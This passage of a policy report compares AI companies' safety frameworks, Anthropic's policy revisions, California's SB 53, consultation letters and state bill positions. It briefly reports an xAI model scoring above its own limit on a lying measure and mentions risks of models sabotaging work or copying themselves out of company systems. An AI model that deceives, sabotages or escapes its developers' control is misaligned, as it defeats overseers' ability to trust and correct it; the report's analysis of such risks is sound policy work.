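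On these figures, the model was above the limit, and the only question is whether the limit covered it. A company could reasonably set different limits for a chatbot and a coding tool, but Gallagher mentioned no exemption for coding models in the framework. An exemption that a company announces only after a model has failed is hard to distinguish from a waiver. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just within the limit.

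### Scores for the promises and for the conduct

Researchers scored all 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks, and governs the process. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers concluded that vague commitments made it hard to predict a company's decisions, or even to tell whether it had kept its word.

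Low scores are partly to be expected in such a young field. But companies could commit to much more using practices that already exist. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted every leading practice found in other companies' frameworks.

A company can also write a good framework and follow it poorly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies' conduct against the eight commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023. It used a detailed rubric for each commitment and based the scores on what the companies had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%.

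The commitment to protect model weights from theft had an average score of 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies received zero. The scores covered only what companies disclosed, so a company that received zero may still have protected its models and may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements quiet. Wang and colleagues argued that companies should disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form that others can verify. Without that disclosure, outsiders can't tell whether a company broke its commitment or kept it without documenting it.

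### When competitors move first

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written competitor clauses, which tie their safeguards to what rivals do. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that under a clause added in April 2025, OpenAI may "adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI could then relax its safeguards, but would not have to.

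Anthropic's clauses cover three scenarios. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
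- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay anything.

OpenAI's clause allows it to do less if rivals do less, while Anthropic's clauses require it to do more if rivals do more or fall far behind. These may have much the same effect in practice. The situation that people worry about most is roughly one in which three companies are closely matched and one of them has weak safeguards. OpenAI could then invoke its clause, and neither of Anthropic's promises to delay would apply.

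Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances. It also admits that it will often lack the information to know which scenario it is in.

### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023 and has revised it eight times. The policy's changelog gives most of the history.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
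| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Kept that promise; replaced preset tests with a broader case that a model is far from the thresholds; allowed six months between full assessments, up from three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added and split thresholds; dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
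| 2.2 | May 2025 | Stopped requiring its current security standard to withstand sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Rewrote the policy; separated company plans from industry recommendations |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Revised the threshold for automated research; added that Anthropic may pause in other cases |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
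| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revised the automated research threshold again; required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a public report |

Anthropic gave a reason for each of the early changes, and several are persuasive. It found, for example, that assessing models every three months pushed staff to run frequent tests instead of improving their methods. It excluded insiders from the security standard because it thought the main biological threat came from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, and that a stolen copy was a less likely route.

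The critique *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* points out that version 1.0 of the policy aimed at "containment," which includes stopping a model from copying itself out of the company's systems, while version 2.0 covered only security against theft.

Anthropic kept the central promise of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* through every revision until 2026. The 2025 version still described a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models unless safeguards would keep risks "below acceptable levels," in a sentence that did not make the commitment conditional on what other companies did.

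Some of the revisions have strengthened oversight. Version 3.2 gave the Trust new powers, and outside reviewers now have a formal role. But the procedure for changing the policy has stayed the same since 2024. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust, which has no veto. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, but this requirement doesn't give outsiders a say in the change.

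### What version 3 promises and what it recommends

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy divides safety measures into two columns. One lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, and the other lists what it thinks every frontier developer should do, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
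|---|---|---|
| Help with novel biological or chemical weapons | Extend its current protections to more uses; advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the likeliest threats | Strong argument that even well-resourced groups will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| AI that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings | Report on capabilities, behavior, monitoring and overall risk | Strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a catastrophe |
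| AI that automates AI research | Log and analyze all critical development work; run ambitious security projects; test alignment; publish externally reviewed reports | Strong argument covering theft by leading states, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and the models themselves |

The plan column mainly lists work to do and information to disclose, while the recommendations require a result: a convincing case that catastrophe is unlikely. Anthropic expects to meet some of the recommendations, including those on sabotage, but does not guarantee that it will.

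Anthropic's firmest promises concern procedure. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months and admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. An outside organization will check about once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures. The company will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns. Its technical goals are public targets in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, and it grades its own progress toward them.

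Nonbinding goals can still produce results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that by October 6, almost three months early, the company had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards. The goal was for the system to match or beat the outside hackers Anthropic pays to look for such flaws.

Anthropic's case for the change begins with a collective action problem: if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It therefore gave up its unconditional promise before that promise had forced it to pause while others continued.

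Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason, which Gallagher quoted. He said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities," since admitting otherwise could have meant a ruinous slowdown. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under that pressure. His point deserves some weight, because a threshold does no good if it makes a company reluctant to recognize having crossed it.

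Gallagher instead concluded from the same account that a company that writes its own rules and judges its own compliance will weaken those rules when they begin to cost money. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted this in 2024. On this view, Anthropic dropped the pause because it applied only to Anthropic, and the remedy is a standard that applies to everyone and is not written by companies.

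Anthropic wrote that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers had to argue for the safety of their systems, and whether the arguments were good enough. National regulation is one way this could be done. Version 3 of Anthropic's safety policy therefore changed its most demanding standards from voluntary commitments into something closer to what this report calls a self-binding proposal. That classification would be provisional, because the policy names no bill or penalty and also allows for voluntary enforcement. For now, Anthropic has given up commitments that it controlled, and nobody has enacted a rule to replace them.

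### Crossing the threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if one of its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically for reasons that plausibly include automation. The second condition requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the usual rate, or two years' worth of improvement in one year.

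According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in a stock market filing on November 10, 2026, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

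METR had already reviewed the relevant part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report, according to Zinner, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, but METR could still publish this disagreement.

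Meeting the threshold triggers the measures in Anthropic's own plan but does not require the company to stop. Under the 2025 text, Anthropic would have had to hold back, whatever its rivals were doing, unless it could show that its safeguards kept risk at an acceptable level.

The finding's effect on outside review is also unclear. Anthropic must get a full review when a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses the threshold. A finding about the company's overall pace might not identify any such model. Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications.

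Three weeks later, Anthropic did slow down in some ways. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents several voluntary steps alongside ideas for legislation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had delayed training of the next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable.

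The 14-day waiting period is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer inadequate and imagined six more generations of models once AI begins to improve itself. The waits for all six would total 84 days. Amodei described the waiting period as an experiment and said it might grow longer.

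The delay to training is harder to dismiss. In October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took the company's first filing to mean that it would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Within weeks, Anthropic had gone somewhat further. But no binding clause in its policy required these steps, and Anthropic can reverse any of them without anyone's approval.

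### How SB 53 makes a framework binding

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The law lets the company choose most of the safeguards, but the "comply with" requirement means the company can face a civil penalty for breaking the framework it has published.

Anthropic argued that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. Shortly before the law took effect on January 1, 2026, Anthropic chose which of its own commitments the law would cover by publishing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and stating that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary.

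In May, OpenAI (2026) similarly introduced a *Frontier Governance Framework* to cover SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, and kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The new framework has risk tiers for cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It has no separate tier for AI self-improvement, one of the three categories in the Preparedness Framework, although the tier for loss of control may cover some of the same risks.

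Companies have ordinary reasons to keep a voluntary safety policy separate from a compliance framework. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning in the voluntary policy, while SB 53 defines the term with specific thresholds. A company may also want to try ambitious ideas without risking a fine each time one fails. But Gallagher found that Anthropic's compliance framework was much thinner than its voluntary policy and included risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them.

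| Anthropic's promise | Where it appears | Does SB 53's duty to comply reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assess cyber, weapons, sabotage and loss-of-control risks using capability tiers | Compliance framework | Yes |
| Follow its stated approach to protecting model weights and responding to incidents | Compliance framework | Yes |
| Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Responsible Scaling Policy | No |
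| Get outside review of certain redacted reports | Responsible Scaling Policy | No |
| Delay development if it has a clear lead and cannot show that risk is contained | Responsible Scaling Policy | No |
| Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors | Amodei's essay | No |

The answer would change if Anthropic copied a promise into the compliance framework, but none of the last four promises appears in its summary of that document. Keeping the voluntary policy separate from the compliance framework also made the February 2026 rewrite legally simple. SB 53 had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, but that commitment was in the voluntary policy.

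SB 53 penalizes developers for breaking their promises, which gives them a reason to keep those promises but also a reason to promise less. If xAI had put its 50% limit on lying into a framework under SB 53 and then released a model that scored 71.9%, California could have sought a penalty. xAI could have avoided that risk by exempting coding models in advance or by describing its threshold without giving a number.

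## What developers asked for in government consultations

A company responding to a government consultation on AI policy can ask for almost anything, including rules for itself. The framing of the consultation still matters, because companies tend to answer the question the government asks.

The largest shared sample comes from a request for comments on the coming AI Action Plan, issued on February 6, 2025 by the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Science Foundation. The official archive, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, holds 10,068 responses. The plan was meant to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation. The administration was plainly looking for fewer rules, though developers could still ask for stricter ones.

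### Coding three submissions

The counts below come from coding three complete submissions: OpenAI's letter of March 13 (OpenAI, 2025), Anthropic's letter of March 6 (Anthropic, 2025), and Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), also dated March 13. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon responded too, but the counts exclude them because their full submissions were not available. Their requests appear below only as others quoted or summarized them. It is unclear whether xAI responded.

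Coding these long letters required two extra coding rules. Steps toward the same goal count as one request, unless they fall under different codes or concern different laws. Requests to tighten or loosen the conditions for selling to the government count as non-constraining, because a company can decline to sell. As before, the codes are one reader's judgments.

| Code | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Total |
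|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-binding | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Other-binding | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Constraint-removing | 4 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| Non-constraining | 11 | 13 | 13 | 37 |
| All requests | 20 | 17 | 21 | 58 |
| Self-binding share | 10% | 12% | 0% | 7% |
| Share without non-constraining requests | 22% | 50% | 0% | 19% |

Anthropic's 50% is two requests out of four, which is too few to support much of a conclusion. Google made eight requests to remove constraints and Anthropic made none, which is a more informative difference.

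These are the 21 requests that would create or remove a constraint:

| Company | Self-binding | Other-binding | Constraint-removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security rules for data centers in friendly countries; computing power for public universities | Stricter chip controls on China and on countries that let chips through; a worldwide ban on Chinese AI infrastructure; priority for data centers in orders for turbines and transformers | Protection from state frontier laws and liability; looser export limits for friendly countries; fair use for AI training; resistance to foreign copyright rules |
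| Anthropic | Required testing, if evidence shows critical security risks; export limits on certain model weights | Stricter chip controls; anti-smuggling agreements for countries that host large data centers | None |
| Google | None | None | Preemption of state frontier laws; lighter export rules; fair use for AI training; privacy exemptions for public data; no liability for users' misuse; no broad disclosure mandates; regulation of uses instead of models; resistance to foreign AI rules |

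The other 37 are non-constraining:

- OpenAI asked for a voluntary partnership with federal agencies, more government data, public financing for infrastructure, a law to expand power transmission, a compact with allies, special economic zones, workforce training, faster security approvals, faster purchasing, custom national security models and faster clearances for its facilities.
- Anthropic asked for government testing capacity, money for export enforcement, intelligence sharing, faster security clearances, security standards, security conditions in federal purchasing, faster energy permits, federal money and land for power plants, wider government use of AI, faster purchasing, better economic data, a study of the tax base and encouragement for companies to share information.
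- Google asked for faster energy permits, resources for the export control office, research funding, partnerships with national laboratories, more government data, better patent review, workforce training, easier hiring from abroad, faster security approvals, purchasing from several vendors, cybersecurity partnerships, voluntary model evaluations and standards for labeling AI-generated content.

Other coders would classify some requests differently. A strict coder might count only Anthropic's testing duty and OpenAI's university requirement as self-binding. A more generous one might add Anthropic's security conditions for federal purchasing, Google's suggestion of mandatory interoperability in government systems, and Google's statement that developers should give documentation to businesses that use their models, bringing the total to seven, or about 12% of all requests. Under any of these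 counts, at least seven in eight requests would not bind the company that made them.

### What the companies asked for most

#### Export controls

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. Anthropic wanted tighter limits and asked the administration to restrict exports of the H20, a chip introduced in 2024 for sale to China. It also asked the administration to consider lowering the cap on orders that second-tier countries could place without review, which was 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $40 million. Anthropic also wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with the US government before they could host data centers with more than 50,000 chips from US companies.

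OpenAI wanted stricter treatment of China but a larger top tier, with no national caps on computing power. Google complained that the rule put "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers." Meta worried most about controls on open models, which it said would "take the U.S. out of that race," according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*.

Each position suited the company's business. Chip controls mostly bind chip makers and their foreign customers, so they put little burden on Anthropic and hold back its Chinese rivals. Google rents out computing power around the world, and Meta was giving its Llama models away for download. The arguments could still be right, since a chip control can protect national security and help a company at the same time. But a request for one is poor evidence that the company would accept limits on itself.

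#### State laws

OpenAI proposed that companies share information with a federal office on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" and in return get liability protections, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. It gave SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, as an example of such a rule. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that preemption would require an act of Congress.

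Google asked the administration to support preemption of state laws that affect frontier models. *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School study of the consultation responses (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), quotes Meta's warning of an "unworkable regulatory environment." Anthropic made no request about state laws.

Neither OpenAI nor Google proposed an enforceable federal safety duty to replace state rules. Google wanted the Commerce Department to create "voluntary technical evaluations" for major risks.

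#### Copyright

OpenAI, Google and Meta all wanted the government to treat training on copyrighted material as fair use, the doctrine in US law that permits some uses without the owner's consent. Meta asked for an executive order declaring such training to be fair use. OpenAI wrote that if Chinese developers had unrestricted access to data and American ones lacked fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over." Platformer called it absurd to suggest that America would lose at once if its companies had to pay for data. More than 400 Hollywood figures signed an opposing submission, which argued that AI companies could negotiate licenses as other industries do.

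The constraint-removing code is disputable here. OpenAI presented its request as a defense of existing law, and a coder who accepted that description could treat it as non-constraining. But how fair use applied to AI training was still being litigated, and the companies wanted the government to side with them against a limit that courts might impose.

Anthropic's letter did not mention copyright, but Anthropic also belonged to AI Progress, a coalition that included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The coalition's separate response stressed the "essential role" of existing copyright law in fostering innovation (AI Progress, 2025). The counts above exclude that response.

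#### Energy and permits

Electricity was the least controversial subject. Anthropic expected training a single frontier model to take about five gigawatts of power by 2027 and proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for AI by then. Amazon wanted simpler rules for nuclear projects and transmission lines, and Microsoft wanted a modernized grid, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI*.

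Faster permits count as non-constraining because they mainly change how quickly the government acts. Some proposals went further, such as OpenAI's suggestion that special economic zones could include exclusions from the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires environmental review of projects that need federal approval. An exclusion would free a project's builder from a legal requirement, so a stricter coder could count it as constraint-removing.

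#### Liability and disclosure

Google made two requests that the other two companies did not. It opposed disclosure mandates that would reveal trade secrets or help attackers get around a model's protections. It also wrote, "Nor should developers bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users."

Google argued that whoever has the most control over a step should be responsible for it, and that developers often can't see how customers use their models. This principle works well when a hospital uses a general-purpose model for a task the model isn't suited to, but less well in the case that worried Platformer, in which someone uses a future Gemini model to create a new pathogen. A developer decides how a model is trained and what it refuses to do, so by Google's own test the developer would be responsible for at least those decisions.

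### The requests that would bind their authors

Anthropic's clearest request for a rule that would bind it appears in a single sentence outside its lists of recommendations. It wrote that if there were evidence that AI systems posed critical national security risks, "developers like Anthropic should be required" to test for them. The government would first need the capacity to produce and weigh that evidence.

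Anthropic did not say how much evidence would be enough or who would decide. On the same page it reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had shown "concerning improvements" in its ability to support aspects of biological weapons development. An official could have read this as a sign that the condition was nearly met, or as a reason to build testing capacity and wait.

The duty would have required little new work from Anthropic, which already tested its models for these risks internally and in voluntary exercises with government institutes in the United States and Britain. The duty would have required more of a developer that did no such testing.

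Anthropic's other self-binding request was for export restrictions on "certain model weights." Its classification as self-binding is provisional because Anthropic did not specify which weights, though its own would probably have been among them. The restrictions would also have burdened Anthropic less than they would burden a company that releases models for download, because Anthropic does not publish its weights.

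OpenAI proposed, in half a sentence of its section on infrastructure, "requiring AI companies to provide meaningful amounts of compute to public universities." This may be the most demanding self-binding request in the three letters, because computing power is expensive and OpenAI attached no condition, though it did not specify an amount or a penalty. Its other self-binding request was for security requirements on data centers in friendly countries, which "could include" controls on cybersecurity, model weights and personnel. These would bind OpenAI wherever it operated such a center.

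Weighting each request by how much constraint it would add puts OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. OpenAI scores 1 for the university requirement and 0.5 for data center security, giving it a weighted share of 1.5 of 20, or 7.5%. Both of Anthropic's requests score 0. The coding rule measures a company's willingness to be bound but doesn't account for each duty's purpose. The university requirement would do nothing for safety, while Anthropic's testing duty was the only proposal in the three letters that would legally require a developer to examine its models for catastrophic risks.

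Google came closest to requesting a rule that would bind itself when it wrote that developers should give the businesses that deploy their models enough documentation to comply with the law. This statement is not coded as a separate request because Google was describing how governments should divide obligations if they created any, not asking for them. Google also suggested mandating interoperability in government systems and combating "anticompetitive licensing and bundling practices." Those rules would also apply to Google's cloud business, but the passage was about reducing the government's dependence on "legacy vendors."

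The available quotations and summaries from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which are outside the count, contain no clear request for a duty on frontier developers. PYMNTS reported that Microsoft supported laws against deepfake fraud, but as summarized, these would mainly restrict fraudsters.

### How the Harvard study classified the responses

Carvão and colleagues made the broadest study of the 10,068 responses. They read 45 closely, including those of 16 large technology companies, and had a language model classify the full set. The model assigned each response to big technology companies, small ones or civil society, and gave it up to two of six "worldviews":

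- Accelerationists want speed, competitiveness and little regulation.
- Responsible AI advocates emphasize fairness, accountability and transparency.
- Open AI innovators favor open models and shared data.
- Safety advocates want to reduce long-term and catastrophic risks.
- Public interest advocates focus on rights and on who benefits.
- National security hawks treat AI as a strategic asset.

The researchers tried two models, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models agreed on about 99% of institution types and about 85% of worldviews. The researchers chose Gemini because it was much cheaper, then refined its instructions and corrected a few errors by hand. After they discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague, 9,583 remained: 16 from big technology companies, 249 from small ones and 9,318 from civil society, a category that included private individuals.

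They concluded that the industry broadly wanted American leadership and light regulation but disagreed about much else. They classed OpenAI, Meta and Amazon as accelerationists, while Microsoft and IBM put more emphasis on trust and documentation. Advocacy for safety was "largely absent" from industry, with Anthropic a notable exception. Civil society groups put more weight on accountability and on remedies for people harmed by AI systems.

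The 85% figure measures how often two models agreed with each other, and the study does not report how often either agreed with human coders. The earlier test on European submissions showed that such consistency can be weak evidence of accuracy.

Worldview labels describe a company's reasons and priorities, so even accurate ones would not show whom it wanted to bind. Carvão and colleagues counted Google among the responsible AI advocates partly because it supported model cards, short documents that describe a model's abilities and limits. But Google recommended them in a section titled "Avoid overbroad disclosure requirements." It presented them as an existing industry practice that governments could encourage, and it opposed stronger mandates. IBM, which received the same label, preferred voluntary impact assessments to mandatory outside audits.

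The national security label covers an even wider mix, including Anthropic's request for restrictions on other companies' chip sales and Amazon's promotion of its classified cloud services, which would bind nobody. The researchers also told the model to apply this label whenever a comment stressed American leadership in international competition. The White House had asked how to sustain American dominance, so respondents had good reason to write that way. Platformer observed that Anthropic presented AI risks in the language of national security, and compared this to a dog owner hiding a pill in peanut butter.

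The study also overstates how firm Anthropic's letter was. Carvão and colleagues described the company as favoring binding rules and mandatory red-teaming for high-risk models, although elsewhere they correctly quoted the letter's conditional sentence on testing. The letter contains no request for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), which Anthropic had asked for two years earlier.

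### What changed between 2023 and 2025

In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, asked how to hold AI systems and their makers accountable. Anthropic's *Charting a path to AI accountability*, which summarized the company's response, proposed several duties that would have applied to Anthropic.

| Subject | Anthropic in 2023 | Anthropic in 2025 |
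|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Mandatory external red-teaming before developers release advanced systems | More government testing capacity; required testing by developers if evidence shows critical security risks |
| Evaluation results | Mandatory disclosure, confidential where necessary | Encouragement to share information |
| Large training runs | Registration with the government before training | No request |
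| Models above a risk threshold | A halt to deployment, with notice to regulators, if safeguards are insufficient | No request |
| Chips and electricity | No request in the summary | Stricter chip controls; 50 gigawatts of additional power |

Under the same coding rules, four of the nine requests in the 2023 summary (44%) are self-binding, compared with 12% in 2025. The four are disclosure, registration, evaluations against a risk threshold, and red-teaming. The other five cover evaluation research, standard tests, outside auditors, interpretability research and guidance on antitrust law. A summary leaves out minor requests, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller.

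Anthropic (2023) proposed requiring developers to register large training runs with their home government before starting them, giving the model's specifications, the computing infrastructure, the expected completion date and their safety plans. The 2025 letter contains nothing similar.

In both 2023 and 2025, Anthropic wanted the government to develop better tests, with a central role for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and thought outside testing important. Both times it also put building the capacity to test ahead of imposing obligations. In 2023 it said that good external red-teaming should exist before the government made it a condition of release. By 2025 it no longer proposed most of the obligations that were supposed to follow.

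OpenAI seems to have moved in the same direction. It advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, though not necessarily in this consultation, but by March 2025 it was proposing a purely voluntary arrangement. Meta was more consistent. In its reply to a different Commerce Department consultation, Meta (2024) already described open source as "the foundation of U.S. innovation." The release of R1, a capable open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave Meta a new argument for the same position in 2025.

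The two consultations asked very different questions, so some of Anthropic's change may reflect the occasion more than its views. Anthropic may also have judged that an administration hostile to regulation would ignore requests for it. Its later statements suggest that it had set aside its support for binding rules only temporarily. When the White House published its plan in July 2025, Anthropic praised much of it but called transparency standards for AI development a crucial next step. By June 2026, according to Quartz (2026), it was proposing mandatory testing, independent review and penalties tied to global revenue.

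In September 2025, OSTP (2025) posed an even narrower question, asking for "priorities for such regulatory reform or other agency action" to promote AI innovation and adoption. In a letter dated October 27, the deadline for responses, OpenAI (2025) argued for more electricity, which it called "a strategic asset."

### How much evidence businesses supply

A company that asks the government to impose or remove a rule should be able to show why. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) measured how much evidence different groups put into their comments. They were testing a common worry about information capture, in which companies gain control over regulators by overwhelming them with technical material.

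Researchers gathered 13,698 comments on 40 federal AI dockets, the official files for proposed rules and requests for information. After they removed short comments, duplicates and supplementary files, 2,664 remained, including 709 from businesses. A language model extracted the citations, and the researchers checked its output against 101 comments they had annotated by hand.

Comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. A business comment of typical length had about four citations, while a university comment of that length had nearly ten. Only individuals cited less than businesses did. Businesses cited 83% fewer research articles than they did websites, and 94% fewer legal sources.

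Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues suggested a division of labor in which companies write from experience and leave the legal argument to their associations.

The results do not fit the idea that businesses capture regulators by flooding public comments with research. About half of businesses' comments cited their own research, a share not reliably different from that of other groups. But 64% of the research businesses cited from their own work had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39% for universities. Across all groups, 38 commenters accounted for 55% of self-citations.

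Citations are an imperfect measure of evidence. A developer may know things about its own models that no one has published, and a bad argument can have many citations. Tran and colleagues did not examine how commenters used their sources or what they asked for, so the study can't show whether commenters offer less evidence when they ask to remove rules than when they ask to create them.

Together, the three letters to the White House cite one academic journal article, a study of software patents that Google used to argue for better patent review. Five of the seven footnotes in Anthropic's letter refer to its own publications or to an essay by its chief executive. OpenAI supported its case against state regulation with a count of 781 AI-related bills introduced that year, but did not estimate how many would become law, how many would apply to frontier developers, or what compliance would cost.

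## Which state safety bills developers supported and opposed

Companies' positions on bills are easier to compare than their responses to consultations, where each company can choose its subjects. A bill gives every company the same text to accept, reject or try to change, though the comparison still has to account for when each company spoke.

The table covers five developers and six state bills. "Silent" means the company took no public position under its own name. A dash means only that the evidence used for the table shows no position. Several entries for Google, Meta and xAI come from the *AI Safety Index*.

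| Bill | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (passed August 2024, then vetoed) | Sought amendments July 23; leaned toward support August 21, before passage | Opposed August 21, before passage | Opposed before passage | Opposed before passage | Elon Musk supported it before passage |
| SB 53, California (passed September 2025) | Supported September 8, before passage | Silent before passage; listed it as supported a year later | Silent; industry groups with ties to Google opposed | Silent | Silent |
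| RAISE Act, New York (signed December 2025) | – | Praised the law in July 2026 | Industry groups with ties to Google opposed | Opposed through industry groups | Silent |
| SB 3444, Illinois | Opposed its liability limits | Supported its liability limits | – | – | – |
| SB 315, Illinois (passed 2026) | Supported by the week of the House vote in May | Supported by the week of the House vote in May | Silent; a trade association that includes Google opposed | Silent; a trade association that includes Meta opposed | Silent |
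| AI section of a Massachusetts economic bill (pending) | Supported | Opposed the outside evaluations; prefers the Illinois model | At odds with Anthropic | – | – |

Anthropic backed three measures that would bind it while legislatures were still considering them, and came close to backing a fourth. OpenAI backed one, SB 315. The table shows no support from Google or Meta for any of the six measures.

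### Anthropic's two letters on SB 1047

California State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 for models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had safety frameworks that resembled the protocols it required. The bill would have added an outside auditor, the ability to shut a model down fully, and penalties. If a model caused deaths or other listed harms, its developer could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offense, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

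On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill as written. It promised to support the bill if legislators made all the changes it wanted, and said it "may or may not" support it if they made only some.

Anthropic liked what it called the bill's safety core, the idea that companies should have a plan for catastrophic risks, be honest about it, and have a reason to make it work. It mainly objected to enforcement before any harm had occurred. The state could have sued a company because its tests did not give "reasonable assurance" against a catastrophe. Anthropic thought the field was too new for officials to judge such tests well. Its own leaders had spent months writing the company's safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

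Anthropic proposed a system based on deterrence. The state would require each large developer to publish a safety protocol and would punish false statements about it, but the developer would decide what to put in it. If a poor protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that a developer can train a model to refuse to help a terrorist plan an attack, whereas a laptop manufacturer can't realistically stop a terrorist from using its laptop to plan one.

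The proposal would leave technical choices to the people who know most about them. Its weakness is that the strongest penalty comes after the event it is meant to prevent, and no company can pay for damage that costs more than everything it owns.

Anthropic's letter is mixed under the coding rules. Its requests for a duty to publish a protocol and for shared liability are self-binding, while its requests for less enforcement, slower incident reports and narrower whistleblower protection are constraint-removing. Anthropic also asked legislators to drop a requirement that cloud companies check the identity of large customers, a change that would mainly have relieved other firms.

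The Appropriations Committee passed a heavily amended bill on August 15, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* reported that the amendments followed Anthropic's suggestions and that the amended bill had "a little less teeth."

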